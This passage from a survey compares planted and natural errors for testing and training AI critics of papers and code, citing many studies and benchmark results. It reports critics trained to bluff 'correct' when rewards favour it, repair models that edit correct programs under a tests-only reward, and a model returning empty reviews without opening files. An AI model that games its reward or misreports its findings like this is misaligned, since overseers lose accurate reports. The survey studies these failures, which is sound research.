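- **Conclusion.** It added an unsupported result. One paper had reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered version also claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- **Result.** It weakened or negated a result that a conclusion relied on. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

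In a scientific paper, a changed score is a detectable error only while some other part of the paper contradicts it. If the inserter changed 0.907 to 0.807 everywhere and adjusted the conclusions to match, the paper would be consistent, and no reader could tell that the number was false. In mathematics, by contrast, a solution in which 15 × 6 is 80 stays wrong however carefully the inserter rewrites the later steps.

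Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the original and altered papers by the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score, not by how many errors the reviews mentioned. As a control, they also made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British. None of the automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits. An artificial reviewer built to always mention the error and lower its score did react significantly more, which shows that the test can detect a perfect critic.

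This test may not detect a mediocre reviewer. The reviews changed a great deal even after harmless edits, and the effect of noticing one error in five could easily be lost in that variation. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, checked directly whether reviews mentioned the planted error, using 115 of the same papers with one error each. Three earlier reviewing systems running on a large Qwen model found 15% to 21% of the errors.

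The paper's own system, ProReviewer, found 27% of the 115 errors with a much smaller model. It reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and notes. After each section, it uses the log to decide what to read next, and every criticism in the final review must cite entries in the log. It found 24% of the altered findings, 29% of the altered results and 27% of the altered conclusions. The 95% Wilson interval for its overall score runs from about 20% to 36%, so its lead of about seven errors over the best earlier system is uncertain. It had recorded some of the errors it missed in its log but left them out of the review.

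### Keeping the evidence in the paper

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Alharbi took more care to ensure that a reader could find each error. A language model proposed edits to 55 manuscripts submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, and the final set of 145 errors included only those that a reviewer could detect from evidence left in the manuscript. Each error featured in many reviews, so the statistical analysis clustered the results by error.

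Some edits changed a number in the abstract, for example a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times, but left the original in the results section. Others reversed a trend or a statement about method, for example by changing the text to say that training and testing used the same data when they had used separate data. Others changed a figure's description so that it no longer matched the image.

Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of the errors on average. Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised this to 22.2%. This near doubling suggests that a low score partly reflects how the task was described to the reviewer.

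The type of error mattered even more. Neither model noticed any reversed trends under the ordinary instructions. But Pixtral caught about 70% of the cases in which an edit added "p = 0.08" to a claim of statistical significance, which by convention requires a value below 0.05. That mistake is visible within one sentence, while noticing a reversed trend requires comparing a sentence with a table elsewhere. The average of 12.1% therefore depends heavily on how many errors of each type the benchmark contains.

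Pixtral had also proposed the errors, and it judged whether the reviews had found them. A person who rechecked 63 of its judgements agreed with 92% of them. Under the ordinary instructions, Pixtral found only 14% to 18% of the errors, so being able to propose an error did not guarantee that it would notice the error while reviewing.

### Contradictions and withdrawn papers

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the same reviewing systems on planted errors and on real ones. They took 257 papers from five AI conferences. One model mapped each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and the researchers measured how many links separated each item from a main claim. They picked one item at each distance, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph containing it to contradict the original. This produced 1,164 altered papers, each with one contradiction.

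Contradictions farther from a paper's main claims were harder to find. The researchers' own system, which reads the main text three times before writing a review, found 73% of contradictions in main claims but only 21% of those four links away from them. Much of its lead over other systems came from the underlying model. The original version of an earlier system, LLM-Review, found 6.4% of the contradictions. It found 16.4% after the researchers switched it from a GPT model to Claude Sonnet 4 and stopped cutting long papers short.

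Human raters then read 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A critic could notice this incoherence without understanding the science, so Teo and colleagues expected their planted errors to be easier to find than real ones.

The real mistakes came from 211 papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, that their authors had withdrawn with a comment explaining the problem. Earlier researchers had collected these papers, using language models and manual checks to keep those with at least one clear error. A model judged whether each review raised exactly the problem in the author's comment or, under a looser rule, a similar one.

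| System | Planted contradictions found | Real mistakes, exact match | Real mistakes, similar problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 41.0% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

In Teo and colleagues' results, AI Reviewer did better on real mistakes than on planted ones under both matching rules, and AgentReview did so under the looser rule, although they write that every system did worse. The best system stayed in first place, but its lead over the runner-up shrank from a factor of six to less than two. The order of the other three, which were almost tied on planted errors, depends on the matching rule.

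These figures also weaken an argument that Dycke and Gurevych make for planted errors. They accept that their errors probably differ from real ones, but argue that a reviewer that ignores flawed logic in a controlled test will also fail on real papers. That would follow if planted errors were always at least as easy to find as real ones, but AI Reviewer's results suggest that they are sometimes harder to find, at least for systems that are poor at finding both.

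The drop for the best system is also hard to attribute to the mistakes being natural rather than planted. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were built to review machine learning papers. Under the looser rule, the best system found 32% of the mistakes in papers of up to ten pages and 14% in those of more than twenty. It found 11 of the 31 mistakes in computer science papers (35%), and with so few papers the true rate could easily be 41%, the rate for planted contradictions. Some of the authors' comments were too vague to match. One comment was only that a lemma was flawed, and the judge rejected a review that had doubted the same lemma. The set also contains only mistakes that the authors admitted.

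### What takes the place of a test

The record-keeping works much as it does for code, but confirming that an edit is an error is harder. Mathematics comes closest to code, because comparing a solution with a known answer catches many faulty solutions, and a program can check a proof written in a formal language. Most solutions are not written that way, however, and the *ProcessBench* experts often needed a fourth or fifth reader before they agreed on where an error began.

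The usual way to confirm an error in a paper is to compare it with the rest of the paper. If the abstract and a table give different figures for the same speed-up, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to repeat the experiment to know it. Recent tests therefore concentrate on contradictions, so they measure how well a critic cross-checks a text, which is only part of reviewing. A biased assignment of patients or a false lemma may contradict nothing else in the paper, and finding it takes knowledge of the field.

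People can disagree even about contradictions. Three researchers checked a sample of Dycke and Gurevych's edits and judged that 90% damaged the paper's soundness. But on the edits that more than one of them rated, their agreement about soundness was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed partly over edits that inserted the word "significant", which some readers take as a statistical claim and others as ordinary emphasis.

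No one can run a test to confirm that a paper was sound before errors were planted in it. Dycke and Gurevych relied on acceptance at a respected conference as evidence that a paper was sound, but the journal experiments give little reason to trust that evidence. Lovering and colleagues found many genuine inconsistencies in unaltered papers, so a critic that objects to the version without planted errors may well be right.

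## What does a critic learn when it is trained on planted errors?

Because a planted error is already known, researchers can use it to train a critic as well as to score one. In supervised learning, the critic sees a tampered program along with the inserter's description of the error and learns to write that description. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques, and a program or a judge rewards those that name the planted error. Either kind of training is seldom possible on a large scale with natural errors, because somebody has to find and describe each one first.

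### What a simple reward encourages

Suppose that each critique earns

*R* = *H* − *c* × *F*,

where *H* is 1 if the critique names the reference bug and 0 if it doesn't, *F* is the number of false claims, and *c* is the penalty for each. For the tampered `moving_average`, a critique that reports only the missing mean earns 1. A critique that reports only a crash that can't happen earns −*c*.

With no penalty for false claims, the critic does best by listing everything that could be wrong, because an extra claim can gain a point and never lose one. If each false claim incurs a penalty *c* and the critic has not yet named the bug, a claim that names it with probability *q* and is otherwise false changes the expected reward by *q* − *c*(1 − *q*). This is positive only if *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 0.25 therefore encourages the critic to make a claim when it is more than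 20% likely to name the bug, and a penalty of 1 when it is more than 50% likely.

The easiest rule is to count every claim that doesn't match the reference bug as false. A reward that uses this rule subtracts *c* when the critic reports a natural bug, so the critic may learn not to report errors that inserters don't plant.

On a clean twin, *H* is always 0, so the best possible critique is empty. A critic trained only on tampered programs gets no examples where an empty critique is best.

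### Three wrong lessons

A critic can earn a high reward by recognising signs of editing instead of errors. To test for this, researchers can have the same inserter make harmless edits, such as replacing `width` with `len(window)` in the last line of `moving_average`'s loop. If the critic objects to these about as often as to the planted bugs, it has learned to recognise the inserter's edits.

Scores are also misleadingly high when the test contains close relatives of the training examples. Eslamloo and Roy trained classifiers to judge single Java functions, using imitation bugs that a model had based on real ones. Their classifiers scored between 0.55 and 0.64 on real bugs that had not been imitated in the training examples, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the test was allowed to include bugs that had been imitated, one classifier reached 0.83.

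A critic can also learn the inserter's mix of error types, as CriticGPT did when it stopped reporting types that were rare among its planted bugs. A test set from the same inserter can't reveal this because it has the same gaps. To detect it, researchers need to measure recall on known natural errors of each type before and after training.

A critic can also learn to expect most work to be faulty, because most of its training examples were. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites an estimate of about one faulty program for every 2,000 correct ones in real projects. At that rate, a critic that objects to 1% of correct programs raises about 20 false alarms for every faulty program. Running the critic on mostly correct code and counting the false alarms would show whether it has this problem.

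### BugLab and its 1,000 warnings

BugLab, the early system that trained an inserter and a critic together, ran into the last two problems. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt built it from two small neural networks (*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, 2021). The selector plants a bug in a Python function by choosing an edit from a fixed list, such as using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments, or changing an operator or a constant. The detector has to locate and repair the bug, or answer that there is none. The selector makes five faulty versions of each function, and the detector trains on these and the original. The selector then trains to favor the versions the detector handled worst.

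The researchers tested detectors on randomly planted bugs and on 2,374 real bugs from the histories of Python projects, which they had filtered by hand to match the same kinds of edit. They also tested whether the detectors accepted the real functions after the programmers had repaired them. These are the results for one of their two network designs:

| Training | Random planted bugs | Real bugs | Repaired functions accepted |
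|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Fresh random bugs | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Bugs from the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Bugs from the selector, plus harmless rewrites | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

The first two columns show how often the detector gave the right location and the right repair. Every detector did far worse on real bugs, although these had the same form as the planted ones. Training against the selector instead of fresh random bugs made almost no difference on the random bugs but added three points on the real ones, so a test with only planted bugs would have missed most of the benefit. Training against the selector also made the detector much more likely to reject a repaired function. The four detectors still ranked in the right order on the planted test, and Allamanis and colleagues thought that random bugs could measure relative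 progress to some extent.

The selector learned to make hard bugs, but not realistic ones. Wrong constants made up 12.4% of its bugs but 3.7% of the real ones, while wrong comparisons made up 7.4% of its bugs but 17.1% of the real ones. Wei and colleagues' self-play design has the same weakness.

The researchers then ran their best detector on popular Python packages and found that only 19 of 1,000 warnings were real bugs. Most of the false alarms concerned constants. Many of these were default settings, such as the number of times to retry a network request, where a different value would be equally valid. Changing such a setting plants a "bug" that nobody could find by reading the code, and a selector that looks for hard bugs will favour it. Some of the selector's other edits had no effect. For example, changing `== -1` to `<= -1` when checking the result of Python's `find` makes no difference,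 because `find` never returns a number below −1.

### Planted bugs first, real bugs second

He and colleagues measured how much of this failure came from training on planted bugs instead of real ones, and how much from training on an unrealistically high share of faulty code. They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly planted wrong variable. It was almost perfect on a test set of the same kind. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test set with real ones, precision fell by about 7 points and recall by about 56. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, precision fell to 3%.

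Their remedy was to train the detector in two stages, first on about 150,000 planted bugs and as many correct functions, then on a few hundred real bugs mixed with tens of thousands or more correct functions. They compared this with four other ways of training, including one that used planted bugs in the second stage but kept the realistic proportion of bugs to correct functions. The table gives the number of bugs found and false alarms, calculated from their precision and recall figures.

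| Training | Wrong variable: found of 336 | False alarms | Wrong operator: found of 491 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | 81 | about 1,350 | 204 | about 1,370 |
| Planted, then planted at a realistic rate | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Planted, then real at a realistic rate | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

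Training on realistic proportions of buggy and correct code removed almost all the false alarms, but with planted bugs it also made the detector miss most of the bugs it had found before. Using real bugs in the second stage recovered much of the loss, and the detector found seven times as many wrong-operator bugs as it did with planted ones. The planted bugs still mattered, since a detector trained only on real wrong-variable bugs never raised an alarm.

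The same second stage gave mixed results for a detector that had first trained on BugLab's bugs. For wrong operators, its precision rose from 3% to 52%, and it still found 32% of the bugs. For wrong variables, it raised only three alarms, two of them correct, and missed the other 334 bugs.

Training on real bugs also introduces a bias, which comes from how researchers collect them. He and colleagues ran their two-stage detector on the latest versions of other projects and read 100 of its warnings for each kind of bug. Half the wrong-variable warnings were real bugs, and another tenth were code quality issues. Of the operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 were quality issues, mostly breaches of Python's conventions for comparing values. The detector had learned to report these because programmers had fixed such breaches in the past and the researchers' program had collected the fixes as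 bugs.

The detectors of 2022 were much smaller than today's language models and looked for one narrow kind of bug at a time. Pre-training already exposes current models to many natural bugs, so they may benefit less from the second stage. The base-rate problem doesn't depend on model size, though, and researchers can test for it with any critic.

### When the planted errors match almost exactly

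*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether making planted errors look more like natural ones is enough to fix the trouble with training on them. The models in the study had to catch mistakes in their own work. The experiments used three small models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B) and two tasks (multiplying four-digit numbers step by step and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles).

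The researchers first trained each model on correct solutions and based the planted errors on the mistakes the models still made. For multiplication, their program might add an unneeded carry, drop a needed one, or change one or two digits. They then trained a second version of each model on a mixture in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four planted errors. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error. The training rewarded the model for predicting the admission and the correction, but not the error.

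The program's imitation of model errors was tested on 100 multiplications that each model had got wrong. For each, the program generated 10,000 errors at the step where the model first went wrong. These included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. In 70% of Qwen's cases, that error made up more than 15% of the program's output. Few inserters in other studies have come this close to natural errors.

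The researchers then cut off solutions just after an error and had the second version of each model continue. Qwen recognised 94% of planted Sudoku errors but 8% of the errors its first version had made naturally. Gemma recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the wrong step. Training on planted errors improved final answers by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about ten points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

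Wu, Kapur and colleagues concluded that a model's errors depend on their context, and that the planted errors resembled the model's own errors but didn't reproduce the situations that cause them. For example, a program may plant a wrong carry in a sum the model can easily do, so the model notices that the line disagrees with its own answer. When the model itself gets a carry wrong, redoing the sum is likely to give the same wrong answer. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation. Recognition of natural errors also collapsed on Sudoku, where moves are easy to check, which counts against the researchers' other possible explanation, that checking a multiplication might be as hard as doing it.

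These are very small models on artificial tasks, and the researchers measured the match only for multiplication, while the largest drop was in Sudoku. A critic that reviews another author's work may also be affected less, because it doesn't have to disagree with itself. Still, the study shows that a close match between two lists of errors is not enough. A planted `+ 1` error in a simple loop and a natural one in a confusing loop may look identical in those lists, yet a critic could find only the first.

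### Paying a critic for its verdict

A trainer can require a critic to prove that a bug exists instead of comparing its critique with a reference bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge short Python functions, half of them correct and half mutants. A model could answer "correct", or answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails. A program ran that input through the correct version and the function under review, and accepted the "buggy" answer if the results differed.

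The critic received a reward of *r* for an accepted input and *b* for answering "correct", even when the function was a mutant. A trainer who plants bugs knows which functions are faulty and can avoid rewarding wrong answers, but Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded them deliberately to imitate bugs that no test catches. A trainer also rewards wrong answers by accident when a supposedly clean function contains a natural bug.

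If the model finds a valid input in a share *p* of its attempts, trying earns an average reward of *pr* and bluffing always earns *b*. On a mutant, trying therefore earns more than bluffing only if *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. One model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so *r* had to be more than 1.36 times *b*. When *pr*/*b* was 0.95, both models almost stopped reporting bugs.

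The full condition is *pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, which is stricter at the start of training. Half the functions are correct, and training the model to answer "correct" on those also makes it more likely to give that answer for mutants. κ measures this spillover and shrinks as the model settles its answers on correct functions. At first κ was about 1.1 for both models, and in runs where *pr*/*b* was 1.25, bug reports dropped almost to zero before they began to recover.

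Spillover can also make a critic reject correct functions. At a ratio of 2, the models accepted 79% and 78% of correct functions after training, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, they recognised 93% and 87% of the mutants but accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct functions. In one run, the researchers left correct functions out of the training. After ten steps, the model recognised 92% of mutants, compared with 26% when correct functions were included. After thirty steps, it accepted no correct functions, down from 80% before training, but it would still have looked like the most promising critic if scored only on mutant recall.

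A critic that stops reporting errors may still be able to recognise them. In a similar experiment with logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov examined ten models that had learned to bluff about whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could still separate puzzles where the conclusion followed from those where it didn't, almost as well as before the models learned to bluff. The reward had changed the models' answers much more than their ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

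The code experiments used one run for most settings and tested the models only on other mutants, so they don't show whether a well-balanced reward also improves recall on natural bugs.

### Repairers that invent bugs

Better evidence on natural bugs comes from models trained to repair code, which must find a bug before they can fix it. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 5,300 short programs, each with a planted bug in one line. At first they rewarded a model only if its repaired program passed the tests.

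This reward raised the pass rate but also made the models more likely to change correct programs. The researchers asked models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The smallest model left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards. Two larger models also left fewer unchanged after training. The training set had no programs that were already correct, and the reward did not penalize unnecessary edits as long as the tests passed.

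Zhan and colleagues then added a score for the edits themselves. They put the model's edit in place of the known fix for each planted bug and ran the tests again. Recall was the share of bugs that the model's edits fixed, and precision was the share of edited lines that the fix needed. The new reward gave two-thirds of its weight to passing the tests and one-third to the F1 of these two measures. Trials on the smallest model show what each part does:

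| Reward | Programs repaired | Precision of edits | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| Tests and recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| Tests and precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| Tests and both | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

As with the simple reward for critiques, credit for finding the bug encouraged more attempts, and a penalty for unnecessary claims encouraged caution. With both, the smallest model left 48.0% of correct programs alone, although it still hadn't been trained on any of them.

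The gains carried over to natural bugs, at least for repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a model with 9 billion parameters fixed 25.9% of the bugs before training, 28.1% after training with the tests-only reward and 32.7% after training with the full reward. For a model three times the size, the figures were 67.9%, 69.5% and 70.8%, and the last two are too close to tell apart with confidence. When the researchers had already fixed the bug before the model started, the larger model broke 8.9% of the projects after training with the full reward, compared with 11.0% before training and 13.1% with the tests-only reward.

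These models had a bug report to work from, which a critic doesn't. The training may also have made them slower to settle on a bug without teaching them to conclude that there was none. The researchers found that the trained models considered and rejected many possible bugs, and they attributed the models' restraint on correct programs to this. But when a model finished thinking within its limit of 16,000 tokens, it edited 85% to 99% of the correct programs, so most of those it left alone must be ones on which it reached the limit.

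## How can a score on planted errors be checked against natural ones?

A critic's score on planted errors can be used to estimate its recall on natural ones, or only to rank it against other critics. A ranking needs only the order of the scores to be right, so it can be correct even when the recall estimates are badly wrong.

### Estimates and rankings

Suppose every critic's recall is a third lower on natural bugs than on planted ones. Critics that find 90% and 75% of the planted bugs will find 60% and 50% of the natural ones. The planted-bug scores are far too high as estimates of recall on natural bugs, but the critic with the higher score is still better.

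A pattern found on one set of bugs can also hold on another set where the scores differ. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that models repairing planted bugs tend to fix the bug but edit more code than they need to. They showed the same tendency on 40 tasks from another collection, where scores were higher overall. The paper calls that collection synthetic too, so both sets are planted, and natural bugs might still give a different result.

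A ranking of critics on planted errors fails on natural ones if the critics have different strengths, because a test with many errors of one kind favours the critic that finds that kind best. It also fails if the planted errors are so easy that most critics find nearly all of them, as with Mahmud's mutants, or if one critic shares the inserter's blind spots. One of the five models Kumar and colleagues compared ranked second on planted bugs but last on real pull requests.

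### Reweighting by type of error

If researchers know how the mixture of planted errors differs from the natural mixture, they can correct for it. A critic's recall on any set of errors is the average of its recall on each type, weighted by how common the type is. For three types with planted shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ and recalls *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, the score is *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*r*₃. If the critic finds natural errors of each type as often as planted ones, researchers can replace the planted shares with the natural shares *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

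estimated natural recall = *q*₁*r*₁ + *q*₂*r*₂ + *q*₃*r*₃.

Here is an example with two critics:

| Type of error | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors | Recall of critic G | Recall of critic H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped comparison | 70% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unhandled input | 20% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Misread request | 10% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Critic G scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.78 on the planted errors. Reweighted by the natural shares of the three error types, its estimated recall is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.51. Critic H scores 0.73 on the planted errors and 0.59 after reweighting, so the correction puts H ahead of G. The ranking can change only if each critic beats the other on some error type, because a critic that is at least as good on all three scores at least as high under any mixture.

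The correction depends heavily on error types that inserters seldom plant. If the test had 100 planted errors, ten would be misread requests and G would find three of them. The 95% Wilson interval for that recall runs from 0.11 to 0.60, which alone would put the corrected estimate anywhere between 0.41 and 0.66. Planting equal numbers of each type would narrow the range. If the inserter had planted no misread requests, the estimate could be anything from 0.36 to 0.86.

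The formula assumes that errors of one type are equally hard to find whatever their source, but BugLab's detectors did far worse on real bugs than on planted ones of the same kinds. An error's type doesn't describe its surroundings, which can also affect how hard it is to find.

Researchers can measure how far the assumption is off if they have a sample of known natural errors, sorted into the same types. Suppose critic G scores 0.40 on such a sample, which has the natural mixture of types. Its planted score of 0.78 was then 38 points too high. The difference in mixture accounts for 27 of those points, from 0.78 to 0.51. The other 11 arise because natural errors are harder to find than planted ones of the same type, and reweighting can't correct for that.

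### Bugs traced back from their fixes

Several teams have collected natural errors that could serve for such a check. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench* from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and fixes. For each bug, they ran `git blame`, a command that shows which change last touched a line, on the lines that the fix removed. If those lines traced back to a single pull request, the researchers took it as the source of the bug and had critics review it. A language model filtered out unsuitable cases and rewrote each bug report as a reference bug. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, 174 remained.

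The weakest of four critics found 18.4% of the bugs and the best found 32.8%. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the same team later tested eight critics and a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, on these tasks. The best critics again found about a third of the known bugs, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

These figures may understate what the critics can do. The last change to a line may only have moved or reformatted it, and the method never runs the code to confirm that the bug was absent before the pull request. The filter is prompted to judge whether the fix corrected faulty behaviour that an earlier change might have introduced, but not whether a reviewer could have seen the bug. The researchers say that they also checked the 174 tasks by hand. The eight critics couldn't use tools to open other files or run the code, so they may have been unable to find some bugs.

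Comments about anything other than the listed bug were much harder to score. In the first study, 3.6% of the comments that GPT-5.2 made in a single pass matched the known bug, but a model judge considered 83.6% of them useful. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to look again for bugs it had missed, its recall rose and the useful share fell to 66.1%. In the second study, with three judges and revised instructions, a second look raised both recall and the useful share for every model. GPT-5.2's recall after a second look was almost the same in both studies (32.8% and 33.0%).

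### Security flaws in public projects

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked their labels more thoroughly. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 real changes to nine projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Public security records describe the flaws. An agent traced each flaw from its fix to the change that introduced it, except in seven cases where the change was a failed repair.

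The researchers then tried to trigger the flaw with the same input in three versions of the program: before the change, after the change, and after the change with the later repair added. The flaw had to appear only in the second version. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 cases, and people judged the other 48 from the records, the code and any test results.

Eight models reviewed the changes with access to the whole project but not its history. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether any of a model's findings explained the cause of the flaw. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. The models were mostly newer than those in *CR-Bench-v2* and had more context, so the higher figures don't mean that security flaws are easier to find than ordinary bugs.

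The next table shows recall for three of the eight models by class of flaw.

| Class of flaw | Share of the 265 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 sol | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe use of memory | 47% | 85.6% | 82.4% | 40.0% |
| Faulty logic | 32% | 61.6% | 67.4% | 18.6% |
| Number too large for its storage | 17% | 68.2% | 79.5% | 45.5% |
| Timing conflict between tasks | 4% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
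| All | 100% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 32.5% |

GPT-6 sol is slightly ahead of Opus overall, but in a test with 80% memory flaws and 20% logic flaws, Opus would lead by 80.8% to 79.4%. Both gaps could be due to chance, and a planted set could easily reverse the order of two critics this close. MiniMax M3 is last or tied for last among the eight models in every class, so no mixture of these classes could rank it above any of the others.

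A flaw's class leaves out much of what makes it hard to find. Average recall across the models was 69.6% for flaws whose cause lay in one file and 38.5% for flaws whose cause was spread over five or more. An inserter that makes small local edits would produce mostly the easier single-file flaws, and reweighting by class would not reveal this.

All eight models missed 23 of the flaws. If their errors had been independent, they would all have missed fewer than one. The models may share blind spots, or the references may be too demanding.

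### Flaws from one company's records

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) built a test from flaws in Airbnb's code. The labels came from outsiders rewarded for reporting flaws, firms hired to attack the company's systems, and Airbnb's own engineers. The test included only flaws that had been fixed in the code.

The researchers used the flaws in two tests. In one, models reviewed 40 pull requests that had introduced flaws. A language model had proposed each pull request as the source of its flaw, and one of the researchers had confirmed it. In the other, models searched 49 versions of the code, each from just before a fix. A language model had judged that each flaw was detectable before the fix but not after it.

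| Model | Found in pull requests (40) | Found in existing code (49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

GPT-5.5 led in one test and Sonnet 4.6 in the other, so even natural errors from a single company gave two different rankings. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on the pull requests remained significant. The instructions also differed between the tests. Models reviewing pull requests had instructions to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm, and Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 without opening any files.

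The sample also shows why the natural shares in the reweighting formula are uncertain. Missing permission checks made up a very large part of the reported flaws, and the researchers attribute this to how people had looked for flaws. They sampled the missing permission checks separately from the other flaws, and acknowledge that the balance between the two groups was partly a matter of judgement.

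### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) draws its natural errors from 90 patches (code changes) that coding agents wrote to fix bugs in Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 60 failed a stronger set of tests called SWE-ABS.

After collecting the reviews, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Eight changed from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail that the bug report didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function. Three changed from correct to wrong because the patches failed on an input that no test had tried. The researchers rechecked every label because rechecking just those a critic disagreed with could only raise the critic's score.

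The remaining set had 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 55% of the wrong patches and two of the correct ones. The true recall may be higher, because a model that examined the labels concluded that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six.

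### Which of these problems does planting avoid?

Collections of natural errors have incomplete labels. CR-Bench, SecPRBench and the Airbnb tests each score one known error per task, although a critic may report others. In one Airbnb case, the ticket described a leak of private messages at one point in a service. Sonnet 4.6 instead reported missing permission checks at five related points. These may well have been real flaws, but the model got no credit for them. For this reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, gives no precision figure. Planting errors does not avoid the problem, as Song acknowledges.

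Reconstructing an error from its fix can go wrong even with care, and planting errors avoids that step. *ReDef* (2025) is a collection of faulty functions based on changes that developers had undone. The researchers checked 100 of its labels by hand and judged 92 correct, five ambiguous and three wrong. They cite error rates of 14% to 50% for earlier collections.

A model may also have seen the fix during training and could then point to the faulty line from memory, which would inflate its score. To measure how much Opus 5.5 remembered, Shen and colleagues gave it only the bug reports and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the reports, and all of them for 38 of 67 bugs. CR-Bench's 174 tasks come from the same public collection, and 63 of them are from Django. CR-Bench used different models as critics, so the Opus 5.5 result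 doesn't show how much they remembered.

Memory does not always help a critic. When Opus 5.5 relied on its memory of the fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews. These patches may have been harder to judge, or the model may have accepted them because they resembled the fix it remembered, despite a wrong detail.

Yang, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by comparing each model's recall on flaws fixed before and after its training data ended. They reweighted the flaws to keep the mix of projects and flaw classes constant. Of the five models they could test, four had lower recall on the later flaws, by 6.5 to 9.7 points, and GPT-6 sol had slightly higher recall. None of the differences was statistically clear, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a large effect. They could not test Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.6 because those models' training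 data ran to the end of the period the benchmark covers.

No published fix exists for a newly planted error, so a model can't have memorized one. But a model that has memorized the original code could detect the changed line. Planting errors in private code, or in code written after the model's training, reduces this risk.

Natural collections are also small. GPT-5.5's score of 52.5% on the 40 Airbnb pull requests has a 95% interval of 38% to 67%. Narrowing that to about five points either side would take nearly 400 independent errors. Planting can easily supply that many, but they wouldn't be natural errors.

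### Designing a test

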